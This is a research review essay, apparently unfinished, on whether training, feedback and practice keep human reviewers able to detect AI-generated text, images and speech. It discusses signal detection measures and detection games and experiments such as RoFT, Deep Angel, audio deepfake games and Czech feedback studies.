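# Can Training and Experience Keep Human Reviewers Level with Improving AI Output?

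## What keeping pace means and how it is measured

Human review of AI output means that people check what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. Teachers read essays that a chatbot may have written, picture editors check images of uncertain origin, radiologists correct automated reports and programmers approve generated code. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In their oversight framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list detecting errors among the main ways oversight can reduce harm.

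People can get better at this kind of checking, but the AI output they learn to check keeps changing. Suppose a newspaper trains a picture editor on images from this year's version of an image generator. She learns to look at hands, lettering and shadows, and her judgements improve. Next year, a new version draws hands correctly. Her training may still help a lot or a little, or it may mislead her into taking a well-drawn hand as a sign that a photograph is real. Reviewers keep pace with AI only if what they learn on one model still helps them with the next.

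### Two skills under one name

Reviewers do two jobs that are easy to confuse. Origin judgement is deciding whether a person or a machine made a text, image or recording. Fault-finding is deciding whether an AI's answer, argument, code or proof is wrong. People and machines can both write accurate or false paragraphs, so identifying the origin does not settle whether the content is correct. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that experiments offering readers only the answers "real" and "fake" treat a machine's paraphrase of a true news story as misinformation, although it is not. They had their own readers rate source and authenticity on separate scales. In much of the work where wrong answers matter most, reviewers already know the origin, as when a programmer checks whether code she requested from a model works.

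In an early experiment, readers could usually tell whether a tweet was true but not whether AI had written it. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge both the truth and the origin of tweets written by Twitter users or by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Respondents classified 78% of the true tweets and 91% of the false ones correctly, but did no better than chance at identifying their origin. Many people already know the answers on the topics used (a flat Earth, vaccines and autism), which inflates the truth scores.

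It is harder to establish whether people who are good at judging a text's origin are also good at finding its faults. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave each of 99 Polish students one AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health, which was accurate, somewhat pseudoscientific or entirely made up. Students who recognised that an AI was involved found their dialogue about as credible as students who took it for a conversation between two people (4.11 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale). Those averages combine accurate and bogus dialogues, so they suggest that recognising AI did not make readers more sceptical overall, but they don't show whether those readers were better at telling sound advice from nonsense. Loth and colleagues found that readers who described themselves as familiar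 with fake news did somewhat better at judging both source (a correlation of 0.35) and authenticity (0.29), which hints that some habit of careful reading may serve both skills. Until someone measures fault-finding directly, though, a gain in judging origin is not evidence of a gain in finding faults.

The overlap is clearest in the cues that reviewers use. A cue is any feature that a reviewer takes as a sign of machine origin or of error, and an artefact is a cue that is a visible defect of generation, such as a malformed hand or a contradiction. A contradiction in a text is both a sign of machine origin and an error, so a reviewer who learns to look for contradictions gets better at detecting both. Many cues help with only one of these tasks. Frequent use of certain words may reveal that a chatbot wrote a text without making the text untrue, and a fluent wrong answer may contain no artefact.

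### Three routes to skill

The quickest way to teach either skill is to tell reviewers which cues to look for. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-minute talk for US government analysts. It included 50 AI-generated and seven real images and covered cues such as waxy skin, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. This kind of instruction can become outdated because it describes the errors generators make at the time of the talk.

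Feedback means telling reviewers after each judgement whether they were right. It doesn't require a list of tips, and people may learn from it without being able to name what they have noticed. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested feedback as one of five trainings and gave that group no tips, to see whether practice and correction would be enough on their own. Feedback can also help reviewers stop relying on false cues. The Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) began with mistaken ideas about AI prose, such as that it is stylistically rigid, and those who received immediate feedback improved.

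The drawback is that feedback requires someone who knows the right answer. This is easy in origin judgement because the experimenter generated the item, but in fault-finding someone must already have found the fault. Fewer people can do that as models take on work at the limit of what experts can do.

Exposure is experience of AI output gained through use, without feedback on which judgements were right. It requires nothing extra, and it is the only one of the three that people gain automatically when a new model comes out, because those who use the model see its output every day. But without feedback, someone who believes that chatbots never make spelling mistakes can go on believing it for years.

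In practice, trainers combine these routes. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people examples of badly rendered faces and then gave them ten practice judgements with feedback, in about five minutes altogether. A gain from such a course is real, but nobody can tell whether the examples or the practice produced it.

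### Measuring discrimination and suspicion

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of judgements that are right. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when a test has equal numbers of human-made and AI-made items. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, Ramos (2026) found that people mostly score close to chance when judging whether a human or an AI made something. This is partly because some samples are tiny. The review's confidence intervals use the number of raters as the sample size, so two raters who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy do not count as reliably above chance.

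A worse defect of accuracy is that it combines two kinds of success, recognizing AI-made items and recognizing human-made or real ones. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that a reviewer correctly calls AI-made. The false alarm rate is the share of human-made or real items that the reviewer wrongly calls AI-made. A course that only makes people more suspicious will raise both rates.

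Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to separate the two effects. Imagine that every item gives the reviewer some impression of machine-likeness. The impressions from human-made items form one bell curve and those from AI-made items form another, a little further along the scale. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere on that scale and calls everything beyond it AI-made. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

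d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(25%) is about −0.67. A reviewer who cannot tell the classes apart has a d′ of zero wherever she puts her threshold. Response bias is her leaning towards one answer, and the usual measure of it describes where the threshold stands:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

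A c of zero means no leaning, a negative value a leaning towards "AI-made" and a positive value a leaning towards "human-made".

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for training. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, a reviewer correctly flags 60% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 40% of the sound ones. The reviewer then takes one of two courses.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
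|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After course A | 75% | 55% | 60% | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| After course B | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

Both courses raise the detection rate by 15 points, so that figure alone does not distinguish them. After course A, the reviewer catches more AI-made items because she flags more items of both kinds as AI-made. Her d′ changes by just 0.04, far less than the standard error of a single d′, which would be about 0.18 with a hundred items of each kind. After course B, she is better at telling the two kinds apart.

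Studies of real training show both patterns. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that a short session made people better at recognizing synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones. Kamali and colleagues trained analysts, whose d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in bias.

Bias can be large even when sensitivity is zero. In the experiment by Spitale and colleagues, readers judged about 37% of tweets to be machine-made, whether GPT-3 or a person had written them. This gives a d′ of roughly zero and a clear bias towards answering "human". Models can be biased towards answering "AI". In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of AI-generated portraits, compared with 84.7% for human observers, but this higher rate alone does not make it the better detector, because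 it also flagged 68.2% of the real photographs.

The share of AI-made items in a test can hide all this. Course A raises the reviewer's accuracy from 60% to 72% if nine items in ten are AI-made, but lowers it to 48% if only one in ten is. About 98% of the texts Loth and colleagues showed readers were machine-made, so a plain accuracy score from that set would mostly reflect how willing readers were to answer "machine".

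One remedy is to show a real item and a synthetic one side by side and ask which is which, as Gray and colleagues did in their second experiment. A general tendency to answer "fake" then doesn't improve the reviewer's score. But percentages from paired and single-item tests are not directly comparable, because the same reviewer scores higher on pairs. For example, an unbiased reviewer with a d′ of 1.35 gets 75% on single items and about 83% on pairs.

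Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same arithmetic to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. The two rates become the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects and the share of right answers that she rejects by mistake. Each wrong answer that she accepts is a wrong approval. Accuracy is an especially poor measure here because good models are usually right. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything is 95% accurate without catching any errors.

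Calibration, the match between how confident reviewers are and how often they are right, should be scored separately. Without feedback, participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* made most of their errors when they felt most confident, and feedback largely corrected this. Better calibration is useful even when d′ does not change, because a reviewer who knows she cannot judge an item can pass it to someone else.

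### Three tests

A claim that training keeps reviewers level with AI has to pass three tests. The first is that reviewers improve on output from the model they trained on. The improvement should be in sensitivity, and the study should either include an untrained comparison group or balance the order of the items, because people may improve simply by getting used to a task.

Transfer is the share of the training gain that holds for a model or generator not seen in training. Measuring it requires both a trained and an untrained group, since a new model may be harder for everybody. Suppose course B's graduates score a d′ of 0.9 on the successor while untrained people score 0.5. The advantage is now 0.4, down from 0.84 on the old model, so a little under half has transferred. If a similar share is lost with every release, the losses compound. Even if reviewers keep their whole advantage, they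 could still do worse than last year if the untrained score has dropped, so an experiment should report the trained group's d′ on each model as well as the share that transferred.

Retention, the third test, is the share of the gain that remains after time has passed. It matters because a newsroom or a hospital cannot retrain its staff every week. It is separate from transfer, since a reviewer may forget a cue that still works or remember one that no longer does. A good follow-up some months later would include output from both the old and new models, because with only the new model's output, researchers could not tell whether reviewers had forgotten the cues or the cues had stopped working.

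Most studies run only the first test. Gray and colleagues trained and tested people on faces from one generator, StyleGAN3. Kamali and colleagues used several image generators, but the same ones for training and testing, and they say they did not assess long-term retention. Geissler and colleagues, who brought their participants back after two weeks, note that research on misinformation training has mostly measured immediate effects.

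A survey of one-off experiments cannot establish a trend either, because a trend needs the same measurement repeated. Ramos suggests that human accuracy has not improved fast enough to match the growing realism of AI content, but the 30 studies he surveys span little more than a year and use different people, materials and tasks. Publication also adds a delay. The paper on intelligence analysts appeared in 2026 and concerns image generators from 2024, so even its result on the first test is for models that already had successors.

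## Detection games and long runs of judgements

People might get better at judging AI output simply by judging a lot of it. Researchers have tested this with detection games, websites where visitors guess whether one item after another is genuine or machine-made, and usually learn the answer after each guess. Researchers can then plot a learning curve of accuracy against the number of items a player has already seen. Players improved within minutes in some of these games and hardly at all in others. A curve can also rise for reasons that have little to do with skill.

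### Finding the first machine-written sentence

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) analysed a game called RoFT. A player picks a genre (news, presidential speeches, short stories or recipes) and sees the human-written opening sentence of a passage. More sentences follow one at a time, up to ten in all. At some point a language model may take over and write all the remaining sentences, though about one passage in ten is human-written throughout. After each sentence, the player says whether a person or a machine wrote it. If the player answers "human", the next sentence appears. If the player answers "machine", the round ends and the site shows who wrote each sentence.

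A player who picks the first machine-written sentence gets five points. The score drops by one point for each sentence the guess is late, down to zero. A guess made too early gets no points.

The players were students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. They completed 42,165 rounds, of which Dugan and colleagues kept 21,646 after balancing the passages by length and removing guesses that looked like attempts to exploit the scoring. Players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 10% and 1.31 points by chance. As a check, the researchers included some news passages that switched halfway to a different article, a change they expected anyone to notice. Players averaged only 2.75 points on those, so inattention must account for some of the low scores on the ordinary passages.

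Skill varied widely. Some players averaged more than 3.8 points over at least 20 rounds. Scores vary from round to round, but luck would typically move a 20-round average by only about 0.4 points, so these players were more skilled than the rest. Native English speakers and students who knew about language models did not score significantly higher, so neither background alone explains the difference.

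The evidence on practice comes from comparing two sections of the course. Students in Group A received two points of course credit for half an hour of play, whatever they scored. Students in Group B earned credit in proportion to their game points, up to the same limit, and received a detailed guide to recognising generated text. Group A did not improve as they played (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06), but Group B did (0.42). Dugan and colleagues conclude that detection is a skill that people can learn.

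The comparison can't show what Group B learned from, because Group B received the guide and the incentive together. The incentive also made people play more, with Group B averaging 148 rounds each and Group A 46. The choice of genre may have mattered too. The researchers assigned each student a genre at random for the first 50 rounds and then let students choose. Recipes were the most popular genre, and players found machine-written recipes easier to spot than machine-written news or stories. The average Group A student stopped before they could choose, while the average Group B student played about a hundred rounds after that point.

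Players could also gain points by guessing late. If the switch is equally likely at every position, a player who ignores the text and always waits until at least the sixth sentence averages 1.5 points, compared with 1.3 for one who guesses at random. Some students noticed that late guesses scored better. Dugan and colleagues deleted every run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 of the 241 players, but this filter would have missed a student who merely learned to wait a little longer. But waiting does not raise the chance of an exact hit, and the players with the highest average scores were mostly those with the most exact hits (a rank correlation of 0.88). So the best players were finding the boundary, though it is less certain that Group B improved by finding it more often.

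Players also gave a reason whenever they called a sentence machine-written. They averaged about 2.5 points when they cited a common-sense error, irrelevance or a contradiction of the previous sentence, and 1.78 when they cited bad grammar. The useful cues were therefore mostly errors in content, such as a recipe step that mixes in cream when the ingredients include none. In this game, judging whether a machine wrote a sentence overlapped a good deal with finding faults in it, because the models often wrote nonsense.

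Players were worse at detecting text from larger models. Most of the passages came from GPT-2, an OpenAI model available in several sizes. On short stories, players averaged 2.26 points against the small version, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 1.65 against the largest, with 1.5 billion. Chance alone would score 1.31, so players lost about two-thirds of their advantage over chance. The drop of 0.62 points is nearly four times the 0.17-point difference between the averages of Group B and Group A. In a smaller second round, the researchers found no significant difference between the largest GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. They suspect that showing one sentence at a time makes the game too insensitive to distinguish between strong models.

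### Long runs with little gain

Later work on whole texts is less encouraging about practice. For *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected 9,164 judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Language models had written half of the texts. In the 7,943 judgements kept after quality checks, people were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". The researchers put the learning effect at 0.1–0.2% and call it practically negligible.

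The variety of the texts may be part of the explanation. The 7,943 judgements come to about 37 per person, or fewer than four in each genre if the texts were evenly spread. A reader who works out what gives away a machine-written recipe therefore has few other recipes to try it on. RoFT players, by contrast, stayed in one genre for 50 rounds. Reviewers at work may resemble either group. A teacher marking thirty essays on the same question is closer to the RoFT players than a moderator on a general discussion site is.

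Portraits gave a similar result. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, built a web game from photographs of men and women and matching images from Midjourney v7, an image generator. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post such images do the same. In 233 sessions of 20 images, 165 players averaged 54%. They averaged 53.3% in their first sessions, which implies about 55% in the 68 repeat sessions. With so few repeats, that difference could easily be chance. Players who start so close to guessing may have little to build on, because practice can only help them notice differences that are still present in the images.

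In *Can Humans Tell?*, the news-judging study in which readers rated source and authenticity on separate scales, Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. But they report only 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each. If every participant judged at least one item, no more than 90 of them can have reached a fifteenth item and no more than 43 a thirtieth. The later part of the curve would then describe a small group who chose to go on. These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's stated minimum of five items per person and median of twelve, which would require more than 5,000 judgements.

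Even with the same readers throughout, the rise could just be a drift towards answering "machine", which was right for nearly every item. In a companion paper on the same platform, *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) analysed 918 judgements from 154 people and took an early fall in the average source score as a sign of learning. On that paper's scale, zero means "definitely human", so a falling score means that readers were calling more items human-written. With mostly machine-written items, that would make them less accurate. The scale in *Can Humans Tell?* runs in the opposite direction, so a fall there would be an improvement. Until somebody establishes which way the scores moved, neither curve is good evidence that readers learned.

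### Fast gains on photographs and voices

The clearest learning curve comes from an older game with altered photographs. In *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) built Deep Angel, a program that finds an object in a photograph, erases it and fills the gap with plausible background, such as sea where a boat had been. Visitors to the website saw two photographs, one altered and one not, and tried to pick the altered one. The site then showed them the answer and offered another pair.

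Between August 2018 and May 2019, the site recorded 242,216 guesses from 16,542 internet addresses, and the researchers treated each address as one person. Among players who made at least ten guesses, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth, then levelled off. The ten pairs took 74 seconds on average. An unbiased player with the same sensitivity who judged single pictures instead of pairs would score roughly 71% rather than 78%, and 80% rather than 88%.

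Two features of the design make this stronger evidence than most games provide. The site picked the pairs at random, so the tenth pair was no easier on average than the first. Groh and colleagues also compared players with their own earlier guesses and adjusted for each picture's difficulty. Players still improved by about 11 percentage points by the tenth pair. The gain barely changed when the researchers left out pictures that a player had already seen, and it was about 10 points when they kept only the most convincing alterations.

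It is less clear what the players learned. About half of the gain had appeared by the second pair. That is very fast for a change in perception, and it fits better with players discovering what the task involves. After one answer, a player knows what an erased object looks like and where to look for the smudge. Players might also have learned to recognise the standard research collection that supplied the unaltered photographs, since the altered ones came from visitors. Groh and colleagues note that the program often left its own distinctive artefacts and that their findings apply only to its images.

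Audio games give a similar curve for machine-made speech. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), players heard one clip at a time, real or fake with equal probability, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They also saw how a detection program had classified the clip. The fakes came from 13 speech systems, and the game more often played the ones that players found difficult, which lowers overall accuracy but should not by itself produce a rising curve. The 472 players completed 14,912 rounds. Among those who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten to 80% afterwards and stayed there however long they continued.

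Müller and Choong (2026) reran Müller's 2021 game with newer material in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collecting 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on 138 systems. Accuracy was 67.0% in players' first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and it levelled off at around round 20. Players started at the same accuracy as in 2021, but the gain shrank from thirteen points to four. This comparison is rough because the two calculations used different cut-offs. In both years, though, the players who kept going stopped improving, so the results give no sign that longer practice could make up for better fakes.

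Overall, players in 2026 identified 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the signs of synthesis as well as before but have become more suspicious of genuine speech. If that were the only change, players would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real clips. Instead the detection rate fell slightly while the false alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. This suggests that players also became worse at telling real from fake, with d′ falling from about 1.21 to 0.92 alongside a small shift in bias towards "fake". However, the real clips came from different collections in the two years, so some of the fall may be due to recordings that sounded odd for ordinary reasons.

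The detection rate also averages over systems of very different quality. Players caught 74.9% of the fakes from older kinds of system, but 65.4% of those from commercial services and from systems that generate speech the way language models generate text. That 9.5-point gap is more than twice what players gained from practice.

### Questioning the suspect

In all of these games the player looks at or listens to a finished item. In DoppelBot, the game described in *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), players instead talk to the possible machine. Small teams of middle-school pupils chatted anonymously with one another and with an equal number of bots, each impersonating one of the pupils. After every 100 seconds of chat, the pupils voted on whom to eliminate as a machine. They played on two days of a summer camp, and on the second day they filled in worksheets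 about their slang and interests, which the researchers used to make the bots more convincing.

The pupils' votes were right 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second. With only 215 votes, the difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.10), although a regression that allowed for differences between pupils and for the stage of the game did find that pupils did better on the second day. Two researchers who read the full transcripts afterwards scored about 92% for both days, so the second day's bots do not seem to have been easier to catch. The rules partly explain the high percentages. In a game of three pupils and three bots, a random vote for another player is right 60% of the time at the start, and each pupil could easily recognise the bot using their own name. Pupils could also copy a friend's vote.

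The change in the pupils' method is more informative than the change in their score. The share of messages that drew on information unavailable to the bots rose from 3.0% on the first day to 15.4% on the second. One pupil asked what colour the wall was, and also asked how many people were in the chat and found that the bot counted the bots. Pupils who had begun by looking for odd wording were now testing whether the other party was in the room. Better writing would not help a bot name the colour of the wall, so such questions could keep working through several generations of models. However, Schumacher and colleagues used the same model on both days, so they did not test this. A reviewer who has only a finished essay or photograph also cannot use this method.

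### Who keeps playing

Games can attract far more people than a laboratory can. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz run by Microsoft. The more than 12,500 participants were right 62% of the time. With samples this large, researchers can measure small changes in accuracy from one round to the next and compare many generators at once.

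A large sample does not correct for players leaving when they like. In the 2026 audio game, 1,768 people played the early rounds and 136 were left by round 50. Suppose that half the visitors to a game are right 60% of the time and half 75%, and that nobody improves. The average at the start is 67.5%. If the weaker players get discouraged and leave sooner, so that three strong players remain for every weak one at round 20, the average is then about 71%. This rise involves no learning, yet it is almost exactly the one that Müller and Choong report.

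In the photograph game, people who kept playing seem to have been better from the beginning. Accuracy on the first pair was 73% among everybody who played and 78% among those who went on to make at least ten guesses, although the second figure also leaves out control pairs in which the program had removed nothing. A curve that averaged whoever was still playing at each guess would have risen from 73% to 88%, and about a third of that rise would have come from the change in players and pairs. Groh and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same people. Müller and colleagues partly avoided it in 2021 by plotting only those who played at least 20 rounds, which keeps the group constant for the first two blocks of ten. Müller and Choong compared everybody's early rounds with the later rounds of those who stayed, so it is impossible to tell how much of their four-point improvement came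 from learning.

Following the same people does not show why they improved. They may have learned a cue that works on only one generator, or become used to the website. Games seldom include the comparisons that would separate these explanations, such as a group that keeps judging without being told the answers, or a switch to a new generator halfway through. None of the researchers brought players back months later to test what they had retained. Some people may have played both audio games, in 2021 and 2026, which could have provided such a test, but players were anonymous and Müller and Choong could not identify them. To learn whether being told the answers helps more than practice alone, a researcher has to choose at random who is told them, as the Czech experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* did.

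## Training experiments with text

Two experiments, published four years apart, tested whether people can be trained to recognise machine-written text. In the first, short trainings barely helped, but in the second, people learned a good deal within a single session.

### Three short trainings on GPT-3

In 2021, developers of text generators often tested them by asking online workers how human the output seemed. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) checked whether such workers could tell machine-written text from human-written text. The researchers recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them five passages of just over 100 words, all from one genre (stories, local news or recipes). People had written about half of the passages, and either GPT-2 or GPT-3 had written the rest.

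Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers were just as confident with GPT-3, choosing "definitely" for about half of their answers with either model.

Clark and colleagues read 150 of the explanations that readers of the GPT-3 set gave for their answers. Of the reasons given, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter concerned what the text said. Readers also used the same feature to support opposite answers, with some treating bad grammar as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine. Many underestimated the model, including one who thought a person must have written a passage because it mentioned love.

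Another 1,170 people did the GPT-3 task after one of three short trainings. In the instructions training, readers got advice to look out for repetition and factual errors, and a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. In the examples training, they judged three practice passages and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each guess. The comparison training used the same three passages, but each appeared beside a passage from the other source with the same opening, and readers had to pick the one a machine had written.

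| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall accuracy | Share of "human" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 63% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
| Comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 52% |

Only the examples group did significantly better than untrained readers overall, and even its gain was not significant for any one kind of text.

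The examples and comparison trainings produced similar accuracy but had different effects. The published figures imply that both raised the detection rate from about 36% to about 50%. The false alarm rate rose from about 35% to 39% after the examples and to 45% after the comparison. Sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly zero to 0.27 with the examples but only to 0.13 with the comparison, so the comparison training, the most expensive of the three, mostly made readers more suspicious.

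Even the gain from the examples is a little uncertain. The untrained readers came from the earlier study, so readers were not randomly assigned to training. The examples group also earned $1.75 instead of $1.25, because they had more to read. Either difference could have brought in slightly more careful workers, and that could matter when the gain is only five points.

The examples did change what readers looked at. In a sample of 150 explanations from that group, the share of reasons about content doubled to 50%, and remarks about what machines cannot do fell from 28% to 18%. But looking for contradictions and repetition only helps if the passage contains them, and many 100-word passages from GPT-3 may contain neither. The training was also very short, with three practice passages and then no feedback on the five scored ones. Players in the photograph and voice games improved over ten to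 twenty answers.

The change of model had a larger effect than the best training. Untrained readers scored eight points lower on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, and training with examples raised scores on GPT-3 by five points. Clark and colleagues did not train anyone on GPT-2 and then test them on GPT-3, so the experiment does not measure transfer. They also prompted both models with three sample texts, which was not how people usually used GPT-2.

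Researchers still cite the 55% figure as evidence about training in general. For example, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions about AI authorship in Amazon reviews, uses it to support the claim that training does not close the gap. But the figure comes from crowd workers who judged GPT-3 text after only three practice passages, so it is weak evidence about what longer training could do.

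### Feedback after every pair

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave people more practice and no advice in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the journal version of the Czech experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers took Czech texts of many kinds, including blogs, fiction and transcribed speech, gave the first 500 words of each to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and told it to continue in the same style. They then cut a passage of about 100 words from the model's continuation and another from what the human author had written next, which produced 672 pairs of passages with similar topics and styles.

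The 254 participants were native Czech speakers, mostly young and well educated. Each saw 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three as attention checks. For every pair they said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written and how confident they were on a scale from one to seven. One randomly assigned group saw the correct answer after each pair, and the other learned its results only at the end.

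The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. These scores are for pairs of passages. On single passages, unbiased readers with the same sensitivity would score about 61% and 54%. That reduces the advantage to about seven points, not much more than the five points from the examples in 2021.

An average over the session understates what people had learned by the end, because it includes the first pairs, which they judged after little feedback. Milička and colleagues therefore modelled how the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) changed from trial to trial. In the feedback group, each further trial added 0.053 to the natural logarithm of the odds, so 16 further trials multiplied the odds by about 2.3 (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 3.5). The odds did not change significantly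 in the group without feedback.

If the feedback group's average accuracy of 65.1% was also its accuracy midway through the session, it rose from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. The starting figure is close to the average of the group without feedback, as expected if both groups started at the same level. The 74% is less certain because it assumes a steady rise. The actual scores fluctuated from trial to trial, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half. Seventeen pairs are also too few to show whether people would have kept improving or would have levelled off, as the players of the games did.

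Accuracy also depends heavily on the texts. Waltzer, Cox and colleagues gave high school teachers and students pairs of English essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. Without any training, the teachers were right 70% of the time and the students 62%. A score of 65% is therefore little evidence of learning on its own, and the evidence in the Czech experiment comes from comparing its two groups.

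Everyday use of AI did not have the same effect as feedback. In both groups, Czech participants who often used language models were no more accurate than the others. However, the expert annotators in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) did very well without training or feedback.

### Confidence and mistaken beliefs

People with and without feedback were about equally confident on average, at a little over four out of seven, but feedback made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Among people who gave the top rating, those who received feedback were right far more often than those who did not, who were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

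In the statistical model, which adjusts for other influences, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of a correct answer by 13% in the group without feedback and raised them by 9% in the feedback group, though that increase could be due to chance. Feedback clearly stopped higher confidence from predicting lower accuracy, and it may have made confidence a useful guide to whether an answer was correct.

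People tend to act on the judgements they feel sure about. A teacher who is certain that a student used a chatbot, for example, may be more likely to accuse the student than one who is unsure. The 2021 examples probably did little to prevent confident mistakes, because they raised the share of "definitely" answers from 50% to 65%, a much bigger increase than the gain in accuracy.

The overconfident Czech readers relied on beliefs about machine writing that were often wrong. For example, readers tended to assume that a person had written whichever passage was easier to read, but they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage seemed more readable. With feedback, this ratio fell to 3.4, so readers still relied on the belief, but less.

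Other beliefs concerned style. Milička and colleagues scored the passages on eight scales of Czech style, which combine counts of 121 linguistic features. Readers without feedback were more accurate when the AI passage was more static, more formal, more cohesive or more varied in topic than the human one. They seem to have expected machines to write like an official report, and so made more mistakes when GPT-4o wrote something livelier. In the feedback group, none of the four qualities had a significant effect on accuracy.

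### Learning cues or dropping bad ones

Feedback could have worked by teaching people what GPT-4o's Czech looks like, or merely by stopping them from using misleading rules, such as the belief that machines write stiffly. Dropping that belief will probably still help them when the next model arrives, but that model may not share the GPT-4o habits they learned to spot.

Much of the evidence suggests that feedback helped by getting people to drop bad rules. A few people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they stuck to a mistaken strategy, and nobody in the feedback group did this. The readability results are stronger evidence. Always picking the *less* readable passage as the human one would have been right about 70% of the time, better than the feedback group's average. Feedback could have taught people this rule, but over the session as a whole they still tended to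 pick the more readable one.

Earlier experiments suggest how much accuracy people can lose by using bad rules to spot AI text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked people whether a person or an AI had written dating, freelance-work and home-rental profiles. In the three main experiments, people were right about 52% of the time. They correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, but also suspected profiles with grammatical mistakes or long words, although such profiles were more often written by people.

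Jakesch and colleagues then asked other readers only to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule based on those marks correctly identified the source 58.8% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from combining the marks of two or three readers, but the result shows that people can notice useful cues and still misjudge the source because they also rely on useless ones. In principle, accuracy can therefore rise by several percentage points without anyone learning a new cue.

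However, Jakesch and colleagues found no such rise when they gave people feedback. Of the 1,000 people who judged freelancers' profiles, half were told after each of 12 profiles whether they had been right. They were right 51.2% of the time, no more often than the others. The short session does not explain this, because readers who started at chance and learned as fast as the Czech ones would have averaged about 55%, even allowing for the greater difficulty of single texts. With about 6,000 judgements, the researchers would have detected a difference of that size.

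Differences between the texts may explain the contrast. Jakesch and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 further on 37,450 real freelancers' profiles so that its output closely resembled them, and they generated text with a good deal of randomness. Milička and colleagues used GPT-4o without further training, at a temperature of zero, which makes a model produce the most probable next word each time. Their AI passages therefore probably resembled one another more. Readers can learn from being told that a text is AI-written only if the next AI-written text resembles it in some way.

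If that is right, the Czech readers must have learned some actual features of GPT-4o's writing, because dropping false beliefs should have helped the profile readers too. The conclusion is tentative, since the two experiments differed in other ways. The Czech readers always had a human passage on the same topic for comparison. The profile readers were paid online workers, and the median time spent on a profile across Jakesch and colleagues' experiments was 14 seconds.

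### From one session to a lasting skill

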